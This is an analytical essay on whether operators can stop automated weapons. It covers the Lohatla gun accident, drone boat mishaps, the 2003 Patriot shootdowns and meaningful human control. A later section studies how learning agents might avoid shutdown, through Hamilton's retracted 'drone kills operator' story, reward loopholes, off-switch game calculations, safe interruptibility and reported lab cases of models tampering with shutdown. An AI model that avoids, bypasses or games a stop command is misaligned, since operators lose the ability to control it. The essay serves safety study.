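Whether anyone had time to intervene depends on which account is right. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the next day, described an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun as it sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. The minister, Lekota, told parliament that a magazine holds 137 rounds and that the burst was far smaller. The later figures also conflict. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) put the burst at one-eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gave eight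 shells in two seconds. The reported fifteen shots in an eighth of a second would mean 120 a second from one barrel, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. But all the accounts that go back to the minister describe a burst of two seconds or less.

If the minister is right, no stop command could have worked, because nobody can notice a swinging gun, decide to stop it and reach a control in that time. The accident would then not strictly be an override failure. If the first newspaper account is right, an officer tried to stop a firing gun and could not, which would make Lohatla the only one of the four accidents in which someone is documented as having tried to stop the weapon. The minister's version looks more reliable because the newspaper went to print within a day, but he spoke before the inquiry had reported.

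The army's board of inquiry, under the retired general Johan Jooste, blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports the board's findings from a press briefing by the minister. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but according to the minister, the manufacturer never told South Africa.

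Shortly after the accident, ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch in the gun, although an army spokesman already assumed that the problem was mechanical. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police later ruled out both software and human negligence. The physical evidence supports ruling out software, because about a fifth of the guns had a worn or broken part, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

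The verdict on negligence is more open to dispute. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun's end-stops were not in place. End-stops are barriers that keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, and Young said they would also have disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems. Young and the board could both be right, because a broken connection explains why the gun could swing, and a missing end-stop would explain why nothing halted it. Lekota said that crews clamp the barrel in manual mode, but did not explain why the clamp failed to hold this one.

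These questions have been hard to settle because the full report stayed secret. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) described opposition demands for its release a week before the minister's briefing. The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald was still asking for it under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, he wanted to know why the pins that limit the gun's firing area had not prevented the accident.

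According to a ministerial reply published by People's Assembly, the army stopped firing all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft weapons while it looked for the cause. The soldiers' union wanted independent ballistic experts to certify the weapons before they returned to use, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before any further training, redesigning them for safer handling, and testing them again before the army accepted them back.

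### Modes, locks and people within reach

The towboat accident is the clearest example of mode confusion, in which a person believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. The captain had every reason to think the hull he was towing was inert, and by the time its movements showed otherwise, he was in danger. The dock operator may have made the same kind of mistake, expecting the message to do something else, but no published account covers what the operator believed. A mode display on the boat helps the captain, but it may not help an operator on the dock unless the console also shows the boat's actual mode.

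In May the Navy's operators sent commands to boats that were not accepting them. The cause could also have been mode confusion, or a software fault that no display would have revealed. There is no sign of mode confusion at Lohatla, where the gun moved even though the crew had it on manual.

In June the captain was a rope's length from the drone but had no control over it, while someone on the dock could change its state by accident. At Lohatla, the soldiers to the left of the faulty gun also had no control over it. A stop button within their reach would not have helped if the burst lasted under a second. One within the captain's reach might have kept his boat from capsizing, because the drone swerved for some time before the boat went over.

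The lock on the drone boat failed because a remote message was enough to release it. It protected against the software switching modes unprompted, but not against a mistaken message from the dock. Manson calls this a "fat-finger mistake", which accurately describes the operator's part in it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, concludes from its own cases that the way the military acquired its systems "set end-users up to fail". The same could be said of the boat's design, since one wrong message could unlock the boat while a person was towing it.

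A physical lock closes that route, but Lohatla shows that mechanical parts can fail too. Pins had sheared in ten of 48 guns, and a console would not necessarily have reported it. A physical lock therefore needs regular inspection, and preferably a second barrier that does not depend on the same part, as end-stops would have been at Lohatla.

### A record drawn from press reports

Most of this evidence comes from journalists, who got much of it from anonymous sources. Jeans spoke to a dozen people familiar with the Navy programme, but his account of what caused the two accidents he describes relies on one of them. Manson drew on more than 200 interviews for her book. The contractors have commercial reasons to blame one another or the operators, and the Navy has reasons to say little. No full investigation report on any of the four accidents is public.

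Incident database entries on these accidents repeat the same few news stories, so they are not separate confirmations. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) covers the towboat accident and was created a year after it happened. The entry lists one report, from DefenseScoop, but the causes it gives are those given by the anonymous Reuters source and do not appear in DefenseScoop's article. The machine-written summary in OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* attributes both the capsizing and the collision to AI malfunctions and omits the human error.

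The record is also biased towards visible accidents, such as capsized boats and collisions. If a stop command fails on an empty test range without causing damage, the public may never hear of it. Successful stops rarely make the news either. Nobody outside these programmes can therefore calculate how often stop commands fail. Anduril's figure of thousands of tests does not help without the number of stop commands sent in them.

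Accounts from combat are even less detailed. The wreckage from the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, does not show whether an operator tried to call the drone off. To establish that, an investigator would need time-stamped logs from the console and the drone showing which commands the operator sent, which arrived and what the drone did next.

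## Why might an operator with a working override fail to use it?

A stop command works only if somebody sends it. On 2 April 2003, an American Patriot battery in Iraq fired a missile at a US Navy fighter, and nobody called the missile off, although the army's inquiry later concluded that an officer had enough evidence to do so. A technical test of the stop function would not have revealed this problem.

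An operator may miss the error, or may see signs of it and trust the machine anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Long hours of monitoring, a crowded screen, and superiors who insist that the system is right all make it worse. American and British investigators examined the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 from several angles, which makes them useful cases for studying these pressures.

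### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, most recently for the US Army. He explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

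Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

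In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct. Some reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but they shot none down. The army came home very confident in the system and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, but by his account he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

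### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait one night after a mission over Iraq, and had just begun its descent at a little under 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

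Nearly every check that might have corrected the label was missing. The software's profile covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado matched it. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the air traffic around them.

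The British board also criticised the US Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board said the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting must have looked dangerous to people who believed a missile was heading for them.

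The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the battery was in, but it describes a crew that decided to launch. If that is right, a person approved this attack, and a stop button would have protected the Tornado no better than the approval step did. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Its longer list is more useful for preventing another such attack, since transponders will continue to fail.

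### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Because the system was still in automatic mode, a routine order to bring a launcher to ready could then cause it to fire.

Eleven days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and the seeker found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed.

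This was the same kind of mode confusion that capsized the towboat in California in 2025, except that somebody at a Patriot console could still have aborted the missile in flight. The army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and they had no reason to stop if they thought they were shooting at a missile.

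Hawley also maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the army had trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, however, that the military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although the published summary gave no detail. Both could be true if training had built habits that differed from the written procedures.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

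The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered those missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The panel found that the largely automatic protocol, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to these conditions. It called for more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

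The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, that rate led the general in charge of the army's air defence centre to request a separate study of human performance. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the study's main finding was a loss of effective control, meaning that the operators no longer made the final decision on whether to shoot.

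The rarity of serious mistakes helps to explain why crews trusted the system. There were two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, so a crew could watch the screen for weeks without seeing one. But when Patriot fired, the chance that its target was an ally was almost one in five. Operators who judge a system by its uneventful hours will trust it too much when it engages a target.

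Even so, trusting the machine was partly reasonable. Suppose a crew had known in advance that nine of the system's 11 engagements would be aimed at real missiles. An operator who stopped an engagement with no other information would be wrong nine times out of 11. Stopping would make sense only if shooting down a friendly aircraft were more than four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through, which is hard to argue if the missile is falling on a crowded base. Two errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but the same reasoning applies to other figures. An operator needs independent evidence about the particular track, such as a flight plan or a second radar, before a veto is better than a guess, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none.

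### The work of watching

After the war, the general in charge of the air defence centre complained to Hawley's organisation of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks the army was asking for something people cannot do. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is mentally tiring, and attention deteriorates over a long watch. When something goes wrong, a person who has only been monitoring the system is slower to notice than one who has been controlling it by hand, and then takes longer to work out what to do. Operators also lose skills because they get no practice while the machine does the work.

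Displays can add to the difficulty. Slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a screen crowded with defended areas, masked terrain and predicted intercept points, on which false targets also appeared. The simulators did not train crews for them. An operator who has never seen the system display a false target is unlikely to suspect one the first time it happens.

American law has long required human control over such engagements, but nobody has clearly defined the requirement. In Hawley's experience, officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the control station. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

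Supervising several weapons at once divides the operator's attention further. If an operator checks five loitering munitions in turn, watching each video for five seconds, an error that appears just after the operator moves on goes unseen for 20 seconds. In the earlier example of the munition diving at a fire engine, the operator had to send the stop within 18 seconds of the first sign of trouble, so the operator would have looked back too late. An alarm could draw attention to the right video sooner, but only if the software detected the error, and in that example the same software had misidentified the fire engine as a radar.

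### What operators of air defence systems still decide

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, asked whether Patriot's problems were typical. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend wider areas and six built against ballistic missiles. Where they could find figures, they recorded how quickly each system can respond in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indications of how much scope an operator has to intervene.

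An operator may have only seconds to intervene. Five of the short-range systems Bode and Watts list, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The longer-range Russian S-400 is said to take nine or ten seconds and to engage up to 36 targets at once. Much of this information comes from manufacturers' marketing and the trade press, and Bode and Watts call their entries indicative. These figures also describe the fastest each system can respond. An operator may have longer if the target appears far away, or less if the first sign of an error comes late.

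Once operators switch one of these systems to automatic, they have only a time-limited veto. Bode and Watts argue that this veto is often meaningless because operators do not know how the software classifies objects, see little of the situation beyond their screens, and have only seconds to object. They describe the operator's remaining role as minimal but "impossibly complex". In their view, for control to be meaningful, operators must understand the situation around them and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They must also be able to question the system's output as well as abort.

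The catalogue documents the speed of the machines, but the evidence about people comes from only five shootdowns, two by Patriot systems and three of airliners. Bode and Watts chose these cases because they ended in disaster, so they are good evidence of how a veto can fail but poor evidence of how often it does. The conclusion that human control is meaningless in some situations is therefore well supported, and Bode and Watts mostly keep to that wording.

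### The approval button

In September 2026, witnesses made a similar argument to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. They were mainly concerned with AI that recommends targets for people to approve. Defense News quoted Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

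Mysyshyn's point makes a semi-autonomous weapon less reassuring, because a person who approves every recommendation without examining it adds only a short delay.

According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera video, and people then validate the targets. The article warns that exhausted analysts may end up "rubber-stamping" recommendations they cannot properly review.

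Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds. If a proper check took five minutes, the checks would take 1,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 25 analysts. An army could find that many, so the volume alone doesn't prove that review has become a formality. The article does not report how many people do the work or how long they spend on each target. With those two figures and the rate at which reviewers reject recommendations, readers could judge the quality of control far better than they can from the existence of a button.

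ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defences. This minimum would stop armed forces from counting a half-second veto as supervision, but the crew in the Tornado case had about 60 seconds and still fired at an ally. An operator who has already decided to press a button can do so in five seconds, but that is hardly enough time to discover that the screen is wrong.

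### People err without automation too

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending. Bode and Watts trace the confusion partly to the way Aegis presented information. The software had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain did not fire.

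Flight 655 would have survived if the ship's crew had trusted the machine more. In a similar case in the Iraq war, three days after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy missile site. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can also help people verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

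Requiring human approval can also lead to deaths. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot. If dozens arrive together, those that get through while an operator is still approving shots may kill people. Hawley accepts this argument for mass missile attacks, where an operator who trusts the system too little also does harm. The argument for firing without approval is strongest for interceptors aimed at uncrewed drones, because a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

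The hearing opened with a story about what a person can add when they have a clear view. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The man's face gave Ellison evidence against the obvious conclusion that the two were hostile, but a Patriot console gives its operator no comparable evidence.

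### Can training and better displays restore supervision?

Armed forces have tried to improve the operator's role after each disaster. After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy paid for seven years of research, which led to changes in the Aegis displays intended to remove obvious sources of error. A later upgrade to the French Crotale system let operators see a target through an infrared camera instead of relying on a radar symbol. Thales, the manufacturer, says operators can now tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. That is a seller's claim, but a second sensor does provide the kind of independent evidence that the crew who shot down the Tornado lacked.

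The army's changes to Patriot are better documented. Hawley reports that the army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training. Crews now learn how to query the software to see why it classified a track as it did. However, the army did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. The same sorts of incidents kept happening in operational tests of later software, especially when testers departed from the script and showed crews something new.

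Patriot shot down no more allied aircraft in that war, but this is little evidence that the remedies worked. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they did not launch again during the campaign. The restriction would probably have been unworkable if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, because crews often have too little time to ask permission.

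Hawley thinks reliable supervision is possible in some organisations. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay wary of small errors over long periods, and writes that Patriot units did not meet that standard. His examples suggest that forces could supervise weapons more reliably if they kept experienced crews in place and trained them on hard cases. This would help less with weapons that have a six-second response time, because even an excellent operator is usually too slow.

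A convincing test of any of these remedies would feed false targets into realistic exercises, without telling crews which targets were false, and count how many of the resulting engagements they stopped. It would also have to count how often they mistakenly stopped engagements against real threats, because otherwise a crew that vetoed everything would get a perfect score. Mysyshyn told the commission that testing should cover realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt the system.

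### Blame for the person at the console

When an attack goes wrong, investigators can easily blame the operator who had the authority to stop it and did not, although the decisions that made stopping unlikely may have been made years earlier by the system's designers or the people who set the training budget. The tactical director who faced a reprimand in 2003 had chosen neither the all-or-nothing automatic mode nor the army's policy of trusting it.

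White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said, in a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reprints.

Iran's account of the shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 followed the same pattern. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 air defence system shot down the airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. A senior commander attributed any mistake to a member of his force and said that headquarters had repeatedly warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles. The operator had tried to reach superiors for permission but could not get through, and the system's short-range radar left about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts conclude that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often bear responsibility for structural failures.

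These grounds do not excuse every operator. Some break rules, as the investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown said soldiers had. A fair inquiry could ask what other qualified operators would have done with the same screen, training and time. The individual is at fault if most of them would have stopped the attack, but if most would have let it continue, a reprimand leaves the cause in place for the next crew. Legal responsibility is a separate matter.

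Such an inquiry needs a record of what the software recommended and what the operator saw. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that the US military currently has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to the wrongful targeting of civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties disclose any AI involvement.

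## Could a learning system come to resist being stopped?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that had attacked its operator in a simulation. The drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and the operator gave the final go or no-go. It earned points for destroying sites, so with every no-go it lost the chance to earn points. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. He said the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

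The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, published these remarks, and news outlets around the world repeated them. Asia Times reported that an American weapon had turned against its operator in "a startling simulation".

Hamilton soon withdrew the claim. In a correction reprinted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, he admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because he considered the outcome plausible anyway. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that the service had run such a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) notes that outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force and its partners may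 have run, and that nobody has explained where the thought experiment came from. But Hamilton was the only source for the story, so there is no evidence that it happened.

Even as a thought experiment, the story works only if the drone is allowed to attack whenever nobody objects. If it needed approval before each attack, killing the operator would stop it from earning points. The same reward would instead favour getting more approvals, for instance by showing the operator the images that make a doubtful target look most convincing.

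### If the test had been real

Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that even if the Air Force had really run the simulation, the result would be no reason to abandon autonomous weapons. Armed forces test weapons to find this kind of behaviour, and a drone that fired on its operator would fail the review that US policy requires. The designers should then fix the fault, or scrap the project if they cannot reduce the risk enough. Wood also warns that developers will hide their mistakes if every bad result brings calls to stop development. In 2007, for example, the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line. A manufacturer under pressure to show no errors could have kept the aircraft away from the line and left the fault in place.

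This argument for openness is convincing, but a bad reward is harder to fix than a date-line bug. In Hamilton's story the first fix failed because it penalized killing the operator but not destroying the tower. As long as a system loses points when it is vetoed, it can score higher by getting around the veto, and testers see only the workarounds that come up in their simulator. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. A hard limit is better, but it also has to protect both the operator and the tower.

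Wood also sees the drone's behaviour as a step towards the initiative that armies want from autonomous weapons. This is harder to accept, because the operator's veto is part of the drone's orders. Getting round it is a failure to follow those orders, not a clever way to complete the mission.

Paul Scharre doubted the story from the start. He told DefenseScoop in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things, but usually because they follow directions literally or find a loophole in the reward. They rarely develop a higher understanding and turn on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell so that it never lost. Destroying a tower could be a similar loophole and involve no hostility. But the software would have to find that loophole by trial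 and error or be able to predict what happens when the tower falls.

### How a reward can teach avoidance

Reinforcement learning trains software, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems for such agents, explains why an agent might resist or seek shutdown. Suppose an agent earns nothing after shutdown. It will score higher by preventing shutdown if it can expect to earn more than zero by carrying on, and by switching itself off if it expects to earn less than zero.

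A system can learn to avoid being stopped without openly resisting or touching its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot's learning method counts the lost rewards, the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that.

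A drone trained this way might learn to approach its targets from behind a ridge, where the operator's signal cannot reach it. This would look like an ordinary lost link on the console. But unlike radio faults, which are unrelated to whether the target is the right one, learned avoidance would be most common in the kinds of attack that operators tend to stop.

Some writers argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. Whether a weapon has an incentive to avoid being stopped therefore depends on what its designers reward, and a drone rewarded only for destroying missile sites is close to the worst case.

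### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. The machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. It aims to produce value for the person but is uncertain how much the action would produce. If the person switches it off, that is evidence that the action would have been bad.

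Suppose a munition has found a vehicle that may be an enemy radar. Attacking is worth +10 if the operator would want the attack and -20 if not, and the software puts the chance that the operator would want it at 0.8. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the munition waits for an operator who never makes a mistake, the good attacks go ahead and the bad ones do not, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A real operator sometimes stops a good attack or allows a bad one. If the probability of a mistake is e in both cases, waiting is worth

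0.8 × (1 - e) × 10 - 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 - 12e

This is more than 4 only while e is below one third. Waiting is worth 6.8 if the operator errs one time in ten, but 3.2 if the operator errs four times in ten, in which case the munition would score higher by attacking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model human error as rare when much is at stake.

The threshold depends heavily on the software's confidence. If it puts the chance at 0.99 instead of 0.8, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 - 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the operator's error rate, e, is below about 2%. If the software is completely certain, it can gain nothing by asking. Hamilton's drone was in that position because its points did not depend on whether anyone wanted the site destroyed, so a no-go gave it no useful information and lost it points.

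Designers cannot solve this problem by making the software uncertain about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to ask but becomes too inefficient to be useful. For example, a munition that asked its operator about every object it detected would be easy to stop but would rarely hit a radar.

The game also assumes that asking the operator has no downside, which is seldom true in an attack. If half the targets escape while the munition waits, waiting is worth 4 - 6e. That equals the value of acting at once if the operator is perfect, and is lower if the operator makes any mistakes.

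Another difficulty arises when the person and the machine have different information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code fits, but only the user knows which version is running. If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, the average payoff is 1. Even though the user is perfectly rational, the best policy sometimes bypasses the user and has an average payoff of 1.75. Under this policy, the assistant runs the older code without asking, because it fails harmlessly on the wrong version, and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer.

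A loitering munition and its operator may each have information the other lacks, for example if the camera sees the vehicle and the operator knows where friendly forces are. Garber and colleagues' results imply that if the munition could send everything it sees, the operator could safely make every decision. Sending only some of it is less reliable, because the best policy is sometimes for the munition to defer less when the operator has more information.

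The main problem with applying the off-switch game to weapons is that it makes obedience conditional. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The same reasoning could lead a weapon to override a tired crew with a cluttered screen. The Department of Defense's recommendation that a vehicle never override human control makes no exception for operators who often err. The game can help identify when a learning system gains by avoiding a stop, but designers should not let a weapon use this calculation to decide whether to obey a stop command.

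### Training that leaves interruptions out

Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that make an agent act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They call this property safe interruptibility.

In one example, an agent can follow a course of action worth 2 if nobody interrupts it, or one worth 1.8 on which it is never interrupted. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first course is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will choose the second course and will never be interrupted again.

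Whether interruptions affect what an agent learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if it does something else. A forced stop therefore doesn't change the estimate in the long run. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including a forced one, so interruptions lower the estimate and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change that lets the agent learn, after an interruption, from an action it would have chosen itself.

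The proof has conditions that matter for weapons. The agent has to keep exploring to learn properly, so at first it must sometimes carry on after someone has pressed the button. The chance that it obeys approaches certainty only in the long run, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a drone with a live warhead. The result also assumes that the designers have chosen the right reward, and in Hamilton's story they had not.

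Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient, a widely used method of this type, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. A buyer who hears only that a weapon "uses reinforcement learning" therefore cannot tell whether its training could have taught it to avoid being stopped.

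Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent back whatever reward it loses when interrupted. Hamilton's drone would then receive the same points for a vetoed attack as for a completed one. The amount has to be right, because a drone that earned more from vetoes than from attacks would learn to provoke vetoes.

### Classifiers and planners

Much of the AI in today's weapons recognises targets. A targeting classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "radar" or "truck". Its developers train it on example images, scoring it only on whether its labels are right, and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It doesn't choose a route or receive rewards during an attack, and its training teaches it nothing about being switched off, so it has no incentive to avoid a stop command. It can still mislabel a fire engine, and the ordinary software around it can still fail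 to carry out a stop command.

A planning agent chooses a series of actions to maximize the total reward it expects. A stop cuts the series short, so if the reward is badly designed, the plan with the highest expected reward can include avoiding the stop. Freezing the weights before deployment prevents a drone from learning anything new in service, but a drone that learned in the simulator to avoid stop commands by flying behind ridges will keep doing so. If a weapon contains both a classifier that labels the vehicle and a planner that decides how to approach it, its developers need to examine the planner's reward and training method, however well the classifier performs.

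A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to assess, because its behaviour can change after it has passed its tests. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, most AI systems do not keep learning after deployment. The article covers two cases from Ukraine in 2026. In one, a developer reported that ten Ukrainian drones without a communications link had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. The other is the Zaporizhzhia strike, in which the Russian drone apparently had no antenna for contacting an operator. The article states that neither case involved AI adapting to battlefield data. If these drones had no working link, they could not have received a stop command, so neither case is evidence of a system resisting one.

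Other weapons in use leave less for a planner to decide. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a person selects the target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone operating in Ukraine, and the drone then carries out the rest of the attack by itself.

No public record describes a weapon that learned to avoid being stopped, in service or in a test. However, *ShutdownMod* (2026) and Thorstad both report that laboratory studies in 2025 and 2026 found some general AI models resisting or tampering with shutdown in some situations. Thorstad considers this weak support for broad conclusions, partly because the most comprehensive study included no task in which continuing would do significant harm. These findings are even weaker evidence about a munition's target recogniser, which works quite differently from those models.

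The lack of known cases among weapons is only moderately reassuring, because armed forces rarely publish how they train their software. An investigator who found that a drone had flown out of radio range before it struck would also probably blame the terrain rather than the drone's training.

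## What should a weapon do when a stop command cannot reach it?

Any weapon that depends on a radio link needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. Its designers have to choose that rule in advance, without knowing whether the link will be blocked by terrain or jammed by an enemy. If the weapon aborts its attack whenever the link drops, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it continues, nobody can recall it.

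### How a weapon loses its link

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a munition is 20 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an enemy jammer of the same power, the jamming reaches it 400 times as strong as the operator's signal. An attacking munition usually flies away from its operator and towards people who want to jam it, so its link tends to get worse as the attack goes on. Hills and buildings also block more of the signal as the munition descends. The link is therefore most likely to drop near the end of the dive, when a stop command is most urgent.

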